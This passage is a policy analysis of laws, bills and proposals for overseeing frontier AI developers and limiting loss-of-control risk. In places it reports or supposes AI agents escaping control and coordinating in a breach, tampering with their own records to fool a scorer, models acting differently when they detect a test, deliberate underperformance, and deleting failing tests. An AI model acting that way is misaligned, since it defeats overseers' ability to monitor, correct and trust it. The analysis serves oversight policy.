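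2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone corrects any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and oversees the repairs.

The layers are sensible, and outside audits respond to a real weakness, since developers do most of their own safety testing. But the accord is voluntary, even if Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. If an auditor finds that a company's controls do not work, the matter goes to the company's own board. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" one day.

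*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) warns that careful auditors need protection from careless ones who undercut them. As in the race example, strict auditors lose business if companies can choose lenient ones, so honest auditors have a reason to want rules for their own profession.

At a meeting with the administration on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each "will aim to" have its board committee review compliance by the same date (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). These deadlines will make it easier to see what each company has done, but a company that misses one faces no penalty under the accord.

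The accord could still gain some legal force indirectly. Arnold & Porter observe that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. Someone suing a developer for negligence might point out that it lacked controls its competitors had promised to adopt. On the day of the December meeting, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on judging the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. This gives companies a reason to keep good programmes in case prosecutors investigate. Neither pressure lets anyone halt a reckless training run that breaks no existing law.

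### Inspectors in power stations and banks

Other dangerous industries have had outside inspectors for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases its own inspectors at every commercial nuclear power station, with access to the control room. It can also close a station, and in 1987 it shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The evaluators now working inside AI companies have some of this access but no such authority, because they are there at the company's invitation.

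Banking has an even closer model for a limit that rises with proven safeguards. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it had improved its management and risk controls. The bank kept serving customers, and the limit stayed in place until 2025. Some Democrats have proposed a federal charter for AI companies modeled on banking, according to The National Law Review.

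Supervision can fail even when supervisors have enough power. The Federal Reserve's review of the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, and that supervisors had been too slow to make it act. Customers then tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Inspectors overseeing AI might have even less time, judging by the speed of the Hugging Face breach.

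AI differs from nuclear power and banking in several ways that matter for regulation. A nuclear inspector can check a reactor's temperature and pressure against known limits, and a bank examiner can measure capital against possible losses, but nobody knows the level of capability at which people would lose control of an AI system. AI models can also often detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, which reactors cannot do. And regulators in both industries learned much of what they know from disasters. American nuclear rules became stricter after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and bank rules after the financial crisis of 2008, but a regulator of superintelligence might not get the chance to correct its rules after a disaster.

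Opponents of regulation can also cite nuclear power. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, and critics blame rules that made plants slower and more expensive to build. Weak growth in electricity demand and high interest rates contributed too, so it is hard to say how much the rules mattered. If AI brings the medical advances that Amodei expects, many people could die because of a similar delay.

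Bank regulators have also dealt with competition from countries with looser rules. In the 1980s American regulators worried that banks in such countries, including Japan, would undercut the banks they supervised. In 1988 the main banking countries agreed in Basel on a common minimum for bank capital. The agreement had no legal force of its own, but each country wrote it into its domestic rules. Regulators could compare the results because banks publish accounts. An AI agreement would need some equivalent of those accounts for training runs, which a company or a government can keep secret.

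## What existing laws and pending bills require

AI safety laws can require developers to disclose information, for example by publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident. They can also set safety requirements, which oblige developers to take adequate precautions or keep the danger below some level. A company with poor safeguards can meet a disclosure requirement by describing them accurately. As of December 2026, the European Union (EU) has enacted safety requirements for the most capable models, American states have enacted mainly disclosure requirements, and Congress has enacted neither.

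Several laws also require a developer to follow the safety plan it publishes. This stops companies from promising more than they do, but a company can still comply by following a plan that commits it to little.

The table compares the EU's AI Act and California's main law on frontier AI with two bills introduced in Congress in July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create federal oversight of frontier developers, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems.

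| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models that took over 10^25 operations to train | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations; most duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations; duties grow with revenue and spending | Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI that took over $100 million of computing to develop |
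| What it demands on loss of control | Assess and reduce the risk; report serious incidents | Report it within 15 days if it kills or injures someone | Report it within 72 hours | Report it within 15 days; be able to shut the system down |
| Internal deployment | Partly | Yes, through reports to the state | Yes | Only if the company also offers the system to others |
| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office and outside evaluators | State officials; no outside audit | Yearly auditors and, for the largest developers, licensed verifiers | The Department of Homeland Security |
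| Who can stop a model | The Commission, within the EU market | Nobody | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary, after an incident |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an order |

### The European Union

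Under the AI Act, a developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold must test it, protect it from theft, report serious incidents, and assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The duty to mitigate makes the Act more than a disclosure law. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which experts completed in July 2025. Developers do not have to sign it, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

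Every signatory to the safety chapter must assess four risks, including loss of control. Signatories must state in advance how much risk they would accept, and can continue to develop or sell a model only if its risks stay within those limits. They normally also need outside evaluators. If a model copies its own weights to another computer, the developer has five days to report it.

This is close to OpenAI's proposal for capability thresholds. In both, the developer drafts its own limits, which is a weakness. The Commission can challenge them, but it needs enough expertise to recognise limits that are too loose.

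The Act is also weak on internal deployment. It applies to models on the EU market and exempts research and testing before a model reaches that market. The code covers risks during the development of a model that a company plans to sell. A model that its developer never intends to release, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, may fall outside the Act altogether. The Commission's strongest power, to have a model withdrawn from the market, would also do little about a model that isn't for sale.

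### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The law does not give officials the power to stop a model.

Its definition of a reportable loss of control covers only incidents in which someone dies or is injured. The Hugging Face breach hurt nobody, so it would not qualify. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that tampered with their own records might have met that description, although they were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer.

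New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (72 hours) and a higher maximum fine for repeated violations ($3 million). The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have gone beyond disclosure by prohibiting developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a similar prohibition.

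Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028 under SB 315, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. These audits can catch a company that ignores its own plan, but the auditor need not decide whether the plan is any good. Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and on how companies handle staff reports of risk.

California legislators have also proposed rules for those who check AI models. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and limited their conflicts of interest. Neither bill, in that form, would have given anyone the power to halt a dangerous model.

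### Britain and China

Britain has no statute that imposes safety duties on frontier developers. The AI Security Institute tests models only if the companies agree. Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence has no government support.

China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023 and apply to services for the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and officials can order them to suspend a service. The rules are binding but focus largely on content. They also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so an internal model could fall outside these rules too. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in 2025, discusses loss of control, but companies do not have to follow it.

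### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it has not become law. The bill sets three levels of duty, with revenue and spending measured over three years:

- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases a new model, and must report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.
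- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, and report regularly on the risks of its internal models.
- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a verifier licensed by the government.

The auditor checks whether the company follows its framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Verifiers must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot get it softened before the government sees it. A verifier can lose its licence if models it has approved turn out to be inadequately protected and it gave no warning. This discourages leniency, although the company still chooses which verifier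 to hire.

The bill comes close to imposing a general duty to be safe, but it does not expressly require a company to fix a serious weakness that a verifier finds. The company would have 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the weakness, and would be fined if it failed to answer. The Under Secretary could make repairs compulsory by regulation, since the bill calls for rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The law's strictness would therefore depend heavily on who held that office.

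Verifiers must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and this test is also open to question. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be $10 billion, so the model would pass. If the benefits were $10 trillion, it would pass even with a 90% chance of the same damage. Developers expect superintelligence to bring enormous benefits, so the test might permit risks that few people would accept.

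The revenue thresholds create another gap. When Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, the company planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. Under the bill, a company like that could spend billions of dollars without having to publish a framework or hire an auditor, because its revenue would be too low, though it would still have to report incidents. SB 53 and the AI Kill Switch Act also use revenue thresholds, which protect small businesses but are a poor measure of danger.

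### How an emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power belongs to the commerce secretary, who could restrict or suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic under the bill if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The procedure has four main steps:

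1. The secretary makes a preliminary decision and issues a provisional order. The company first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. It can cover training and internal use as well as release, and normally extends to modified versions of the model.
3. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.
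4. The secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one, which needs written findings and lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs new findings.

The company can challenge a final order in the federal court in Washington, but before an order is final, courts can hear only constitutional objections. The government could therefore stop a model for about six weeks before any judge considered whether it had good reason to. This gives one official a lot of power, though the secretary must notify Congress within three days and defend the order at the hearing. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

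An order could stop a model that testers had found dangerous, but it would be of little use during an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face. The secretary is also not required to issue an order, even after a verifier reports an imminent danger, so an administration that doubts such dangers might not use the power.

The bill requires every developer it covers to report a loss of control within 72 hours. Unlike California's law, it applies even if no one was injured. But it does not define "loss of control." A company might argue that it had kept control if staff could still have shut the agents down, even though nobody had noticed what the agents were doing. The Under Secretary or the courts would have to decide whether that counts as control.

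### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, which was introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, according to the official record. The bill would require companies to be able to stop a system from producing output, cut off its users and shut it down completely. This safety requirement is narrow because a company could still sell a very dangerous system as long as it had a working switch, and the switch would not affect copies running on other people's computers.

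Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill defines loss of control, but the definition is very broad. It covers a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, it could include a programming assistant that deletes a failing test so that the remaining tests pass. Companies might have to report thousands of trivial cases, which could make the serious ones harder to find.

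In another respect, the definition is too narrow because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began in a structured test. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents reached a real company, since the bill describes red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. Most of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, so the case would probably have to rely on the few that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

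Under the Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown only after an incident, while the FRONTIER Act would also allow an order beforehand. Congress could combine the two bills, but would have to change their wording. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own procedure or under another law that expressly refers to it. The Kill Switch Act does not refer to that procedure, so if both bills passed unchanged, a company could argue that some of the secretary's shutdown orders were unenforceable.

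### Proposals from Anthropic and the Senate

Anthropic has privately given members of Congress its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators. The evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The government could block a model only for a danger arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, and the danger would have to be about as severe as the one in the FRONTIER Act.

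Under this draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, and no other agency could suspend it. Requiring a judge's order better protects companies from a vindictive government, which some critics of regulation fear. But it also takes time, and the judge would have to assess technical evidence on which experts disagree. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours in other kinds of cases, so the delay could be short if the department has its evidence ready, though that evidence is much harder to prepare for a danger that has never occurred.

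Senators have discussed a broader "duty of care" for AI developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

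A duty of care is flexible because what counts as reasonable can change with the technology. But it leaves companies unsure what they have to do. Courts also often judge reasonableness by what other companies do, so if the whole industry takes too little care, a court may consider a careless company's conduct reasonable.

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, has published a framework of six principles that calls for independent audits before release and enforceable safety standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), companies would also have to promptly report any loss of control over autonomous agents, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement. The standards would require companies to make their systems safe,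 but they still have to be written, and the framework is not yet a bill.

Ro Khanna's planned bill is closest to the principle that safeguards should come first. According to Crowell & Moring, it would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. Companies would then need to know in advance which models had that capability, and AI systems already help build their successors.

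### The dispute over state law

When a federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law prevails. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, which lawyers call preemption. Supporters of a federal AI law disagree about whether it should be a ceiling, which would override even stricter state rules, or a floor, which would override only weaker ones.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to reject a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In February 2026, the administration told Republican leaders in Utah's Senate that a frontier safety bill by Republican Doug Fiefia was "unfixable", and the bill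 died there (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

A Federal Trade Commission proposal would treat state laws like Colorado's as partly overridden. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws in this way. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes his group's objection to the proposal. His argument is strong for executive orders, which can tell federal lawyers to sue but cannot repeal a state's statute. Lawsuits can still put pressure on states, though. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the suits against it.

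In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed overriding state AI laws for three years in a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Trahan as saying the draft would meet the challenges of AI "without smothering American innovation". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override the three state laws on frontier developers. A letter opposing the override was signed by 203 state legislators.

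The FRONTIER Act replaced that freeze with a clause that covers fewer subjects but never expires. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. States could still regulate the people who use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. Fiefia has attacked the bill's three-year override, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three-year limit was in the June draft, so his objection applies even more strongly to the July bill.

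The July text also leaves unclear whether existing state laws impose "new" obligations. It sets no delayed start date for the override, although developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. If the clause applied to existing laws, California could lose its power to enforce its rules months before the federal ones replaced them.

Supporters of a single national standard say that differing state rules burden companies that operate nationwide. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argues that the cost falls hardest on small businesses. His argument is good for state AI laws in general but weak for frontier laws, whose main duties apply to a few very large companies. A developer that must report an incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. CCIA estimates that preemption would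 save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but this figure rests on the group's own assumptions and concerns state AI laws in general.

A better argument for national rules on loss of control is that an escaped agent would not stop at a state border, and a state may lack the experts to judge a frontier model. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. But this is a reason for Congress to pass a strong law, not to forbid stronger state laws. States have so far acted sooner than Congress, and a permanent ban on stronger state laws would prevent them from responding if the federal rules became outdated.

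Trahan has since moved towards making the federal law a minimum standard. On 19 November she released an outline under which more protective state laws would survive, but she has not released the full text. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, her new version would also require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Courts might struggle to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state law might require reports within 24 hours but only when someone is hurt, while the federal law might allow 72 hours but cover every loss of control.

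### What the November elections changed

From January 2027, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress and their committees, which can demand documents and testimony. They could therefore force disclosure without passing a law. The National Law Review reports that senior House Democrats have already asked five frontier AI developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Developers face no penalty for ignoring the request, but a committee can follow it with a subpoena. Senator Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate committee that handles much of the AI legislation. Congress is also now much less likely to override state AI laws.

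New legislation faces the same obstacles as the bill to ban superintelligence. Even with every Democratic senator in favour, a bill would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could then veto it. Proposals with sponsors in both parties have a better chance of overcoming a filibuster, but a floor for state laws may reduce Republican support for the FRONTIER Act. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends will lapse.

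Supporters could attach safety rules to a bill that the president needs, such as the annual defence budget. A serious incident could also change how Republicans vote. In an October survey cited by The National Law Review, 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation. A bipartisan group of House members has formed a caucus to write AI safety bills and respond to incidents.

State bills don't face the U.S. Senate filibuster or a presidential veto. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. These states could copy New York's reporting rules or Illinois's audits fairly quickly. A law that lets officials stop a frontier AI model would be a bigger step, and no state has yet passed one.

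## What a binding standard would have to measure and enforce

A legislature that requires developers to prove their safeguards before they build more capable systems must also specify which systems the rule covers, how much proof is enough, and how to catch a developer who ignores the rule, including one in another country.

### Counting computation

Most laws on frontier AI apply above a certain amount of training compute, the number of operations it takes to train a model. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so its duties can begin before the model exists. A regulator can also check the developer's figure against the number of chips used and how long they ran.

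The difficulty is that the same compute produces more capable models every year. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software alone doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about 15 months, so a model that takes 10^26 operations to train in December 2026 would take 10^25 by early 2028 and 10^24 by mid-2029. At the slower pace that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a tenfold gain takes about 25 months.

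The effect of an ageing compute threshold depends on the rule attached to it. If crossing the threshold triggers safety duties, the leading developers will probably stay above it, because they keep using more compute, but companies a year or two behind them could build equally capable models without reaching it. If the threshold is a cap that nobody may exceed, it loosens with age, allowing developers to build more capable models within the same limit.

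A regulator could lower the compute threshold regularly, but each reduction would cover more developers, many of them with models that had become unremarkable. An intelligence explosion would leave little time for such updates. In the example where software quality eventually doubles every two weeks, developers would need only a tenth of the compute to reach the same capability after less than seven weeks.

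A developer can make models more capable with little extra training compute, for example by training a small model on a large model's answers or by giving a finished model more time to reason. Regulators can therefore reasonably use training compute to decide which developers to inspect, but it is a poor measure of which models are dangerous.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

A law could instead apply to models that can, for example, break into a well-defended network. Such a rule would track what people fear more closely, but nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then the developer may already be using it internally.

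Tests also become less useful as models improve. In his post on perplexity, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that models had largely mastered GPT-3-era benchmarks by the time GPT-4 arrived. If lawmakers had set a threshold on one of those tests in 2020, nearly every serious model would have crossed it within a few years, and it would no longer have distinguished the dangerous ones.

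Testing can confirm a dangerous ability more reliably than it can rule one out. A model that breaks into a practice network clearly has the ability, but one that fails may have been given the wrong tools, or may have recognised the test and held back. A legal threshold makes missed abilities more likely, because a developer whose model scores above it faces months of delay and so has little reason to look for the model's best performance. Outside testers would reduce this conflict of interest if they had enough time and access.

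### What perplexity measures

Altman and Brockman think perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, is the most promising basis for shared thresholds, and call it their "closest approximation of model IQ". It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The calculation works like this:

1. Give the model part of a text and have it assign a probability to every possible next token.
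2. Record the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next.
3. Repeat this through the whole text, take the logarithm of each recorded probability, and average them.
4. Reverse the sign of the average. This is the log-perplexity, and lower is better.

If a model gives the right tokens probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛, for example, their geometric mean is ¼. Its perplexity is therefore 4, the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely options. Its log-perplexity is about 1.39 with natural logarithms, which researchers normally use.

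The same conversion makes OpenAI's published figures easier to interpret.

| Stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

The whole distance from the first ChatGPT to original mathematics is about ten percentage points, so small differences clearly matter.

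Pachocki favors perplexity because most surprising new abilities have come from better prediction, and because the measure remains useful after benchmarks no longer are. It also reflects gains from more efficient software, which a compute threshold misses. This matters because Pachocki thinks AI could produce many improvements in quick succession in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as early as 2027.

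### Where perplexity falls short

The best evidence against relying on perplexity alone comes from OpenAI's record. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. During that time OpenAI's models learned to reason at length and work as agents, almost entirely in later stages of training. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have let all of those models through.

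This gap is serious for a rule about loss of control, because perplexity is a poor guide to whether a system can use tools, pursue a goal for days or coordinate with copies of itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face learned to persist and cooperate through reinforcement learning after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

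Comparing different companies' models is also difficult, partly because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character program equally well, with a total loss of 200. One splits the program into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their log-perplexities, or average losses per token, are 0.80 and 1.00, so the second looks about as weak as GPT-3.5 although it is just as good as the first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this.

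Choosing the text is a harder problem. OpenAI's published scores measure how well its models predict the company's internal code, so outsiders cannot reproduce them. If regulators published a standard text, developers could train on it, and a very low score might only mean that a model had memorised it. An independent body would probably have to keep a secret collection and test every model on it just after pretraining. Even then, a developer could do badly on purpose by leaving similar text out of the training data.

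Some text is impossible to predict, so a model's error can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it could go. If the lowest possible error were 0.60, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.62 would remove four fifths of what was left. Evenly spaced thresholds might therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

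Mowshowitz still wants every leading developer to publish its perplexity scores. He suggests first following how the scores change within one company's family of models, which avoids most of the problems of comparison. Regulators could then also see a sudden acceleration, even if nobody could say which score was dangerous. A legal threshold would need to use perplexity alongside tests of fully trained agents with their tools.

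### Who has to prove what

Once a model crosses a threshold, somebody has to decide whether the developer may proceed, and the evidence will often be inconclusive. Suppose a developer's tests cannot show whether its new agent would resist being switched off. Under a law like California's, which requires only a published safety plan, the developer can release the agent as long as it has followed the plan.

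Amodei proposes a stricter standard. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he would let regulators block training or deployment above certain capability thresholds if a model lacked matching safeguards. How strict the standard would be depends on whether the regulator would have to show the safeguards were inadequate or the developer would have to show they were adequate.

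The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) puts the burden on the developer. It sorts systems by how many of three properties they have at a high level: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
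| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved estimate that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A certified mathematical proof that people can control the system |
| 4 | Above 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

AlphaFold belongs in tier 1 because it is highly capable at one task but neither general nor autonomous. Tier 4 systems would remain prohibited until countries agreed to lift the limit on computation.

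It makes sense to require stronger evidence of safety from developers when a model could do more harm. Suppose that blocking a safe model costs society $10 billion in lost benefits, while releasing a dangerous one costs $10 trillion. Blocking is better if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 0.1%, so a developer should have to rule out even a small risk. If the dangerous model would do only $20 billion of damage, blocking is better only if the chance exceeds one in three, and a regulator can reasonably allow a model whose safety is uncertain.

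### When a demand for proof becomes a ban

The upper tiers require evidence that developers do not know how to produce. For tier 2, the Future of Life Institute cites nuclear power, where it says companies must show that the yearly risk of a meltdown is below one in a million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's usual benchmark for damage to a reactor core is looser, about one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, but there are no such rates for the ways an AI agent might go wrong.

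A developer cannot easily establish that an agent is safe by testing alone. To be 95% confident that the agent causes serious harm in fewer than one task in a million, the developer would have to run about three million tasks without any serious harm. The tasks would also have to resemble real use, and the agent would have to behave the same way during tests as it does otherwise.

Tier 3 goes further and calls for proof that a system will never resist being turned off. Nobody can prove this about a large neural network. The institute hopes that AI will instead write ordinary programs that do what a network has learned, along with proofs that people can check. Nobody has done this for anything close to a frontier model.

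The strongest agents of late 2026 arguably belong in tier 3 already, since they complete long tasks without supervision in many fields and match experts in a good number of them. If so, the standards would prohibit companies from selling them until somebody made a mathematical breakthrough. Such standards would in effect be a ban, and legislators should debate them as one.

Supporters may not mind. The institute argues that specialised tools could provide nearly all the benefits people want from AI, and that strict rules would encourage companies to find ways of meeting them. That incentive works best when companies know roughly what would satisfy the rules. Drug companies can meet a demanding standard because they and their regulators agree on a method, a series of trials that starts with a few volunteers. If AI developers thought the required proof was impossible, they might put their money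 into changing the law or moving abroad.

A regulator could instead require developers to prove narrower claims, such as that staff can stop every copy of a model within a minute or, as Altman and Brockman want, that people can monitor it. If the law required every new model to be at least as easy to monitor as the one before it, OpenAI could not have released GPT-6 Astra in September. Developers could meet that rule, though perhaps only by giving up some capability. The rule would not address other dangers, because people might monitor a system well and still fail to stop it in time.

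### Proposals for automated research

Chan and colleagues focus on AI systems that do AI research, since these could speed up everything else. Their proposals would apply mainly to companies whose systems are at the frontier of this work, which would avoid the gap that revenue thresholds leave.

They would start by requiring companies to report to governments and outside auditors. In their view, current reporting rules either fail to cover the use of AI in a company's own research or do not specify what the company should measure. Reports could include:

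- how much of the research AI systems do, and how quickly the software is becoming more efficient;
- how spending divides between people, experiments and running AI researchers;
- how the company decides to give those systems wider use, and who oversees them;
- incidents involving internal systems.

Some of these figures would be hard to compare. If an AI system writes the code for an experiment that a person designed, one company might credit the AI with most of the work and another with little of it. A regulator would need common definitions, and auditors would need to see the underlying records.

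Reports alone would not stop anything, so Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments consider having outsiders evaluate a new model before a company uses it internally. This would close a gap in laws that apply only once a model is released. Internal use of an automated researcher may be more dangerous than its release, because the system would have access to the code, data and chips used to build its successors.

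Another proposal is to run some automated research on networks with no outside connection. Inspectors could check this more easily than most requirements, since they could look for cables and wireless equipment instead of assessing a model's goals. Isolation would slow research that needs outside information.

Limiting how fast capabilities may increase would be the most direct way to keep progress within people's ability to oversee it, but it would require a unit of capability. Perplexity is better suited to this purpose than to marking a danger point, because developers can track it during training and stop at the limit. If the law allowed log-perplexity to fall by 0.02 every six months, a company at 0.76 would need 18 months to reach 0.70. The company could still make its models much more capable through later training, so the law would have to limit those gains too.

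A waiting period, such as the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes before a new model may help build its successor, doesn't require a unit for measuring capability. But a company could avoid it by describing a new model as an update to an old one, or by improving one model continuously. The law would have to define what counts as a new model, probably by how much additional training it had received or how much its test scores had risen.

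Chan and colleagues also want companies, governments and data centre operators to plan how they could pause particular research jobs. Pausing those jobs would be far less disruptive than cutting power to a building that also serves hospitals and banks. They stress that progress in an intelligence explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking, so a government would need its plans and legal powers ready beforehand.

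Chan and colleagues also worry that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing research at every company except one it favoured. Favouritism would be easier to detect if all companies faced the same limit and any exemptions were published, though somebody would still have to judge whether a company's monitoring was good enough.

### What inspectors in another country could verify

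Large amounts of computing power are hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in training. A training run of 10^27 operations would need about 320,000 of these chips for 90 days. Together with cooling and other equipment, the chips would use around 450 megawatts, as much as a mid-sized power station produces. Satellites can photograph the buildings and power lines, and because few companies make advanced chips, sales records could show roughly where the chips went.

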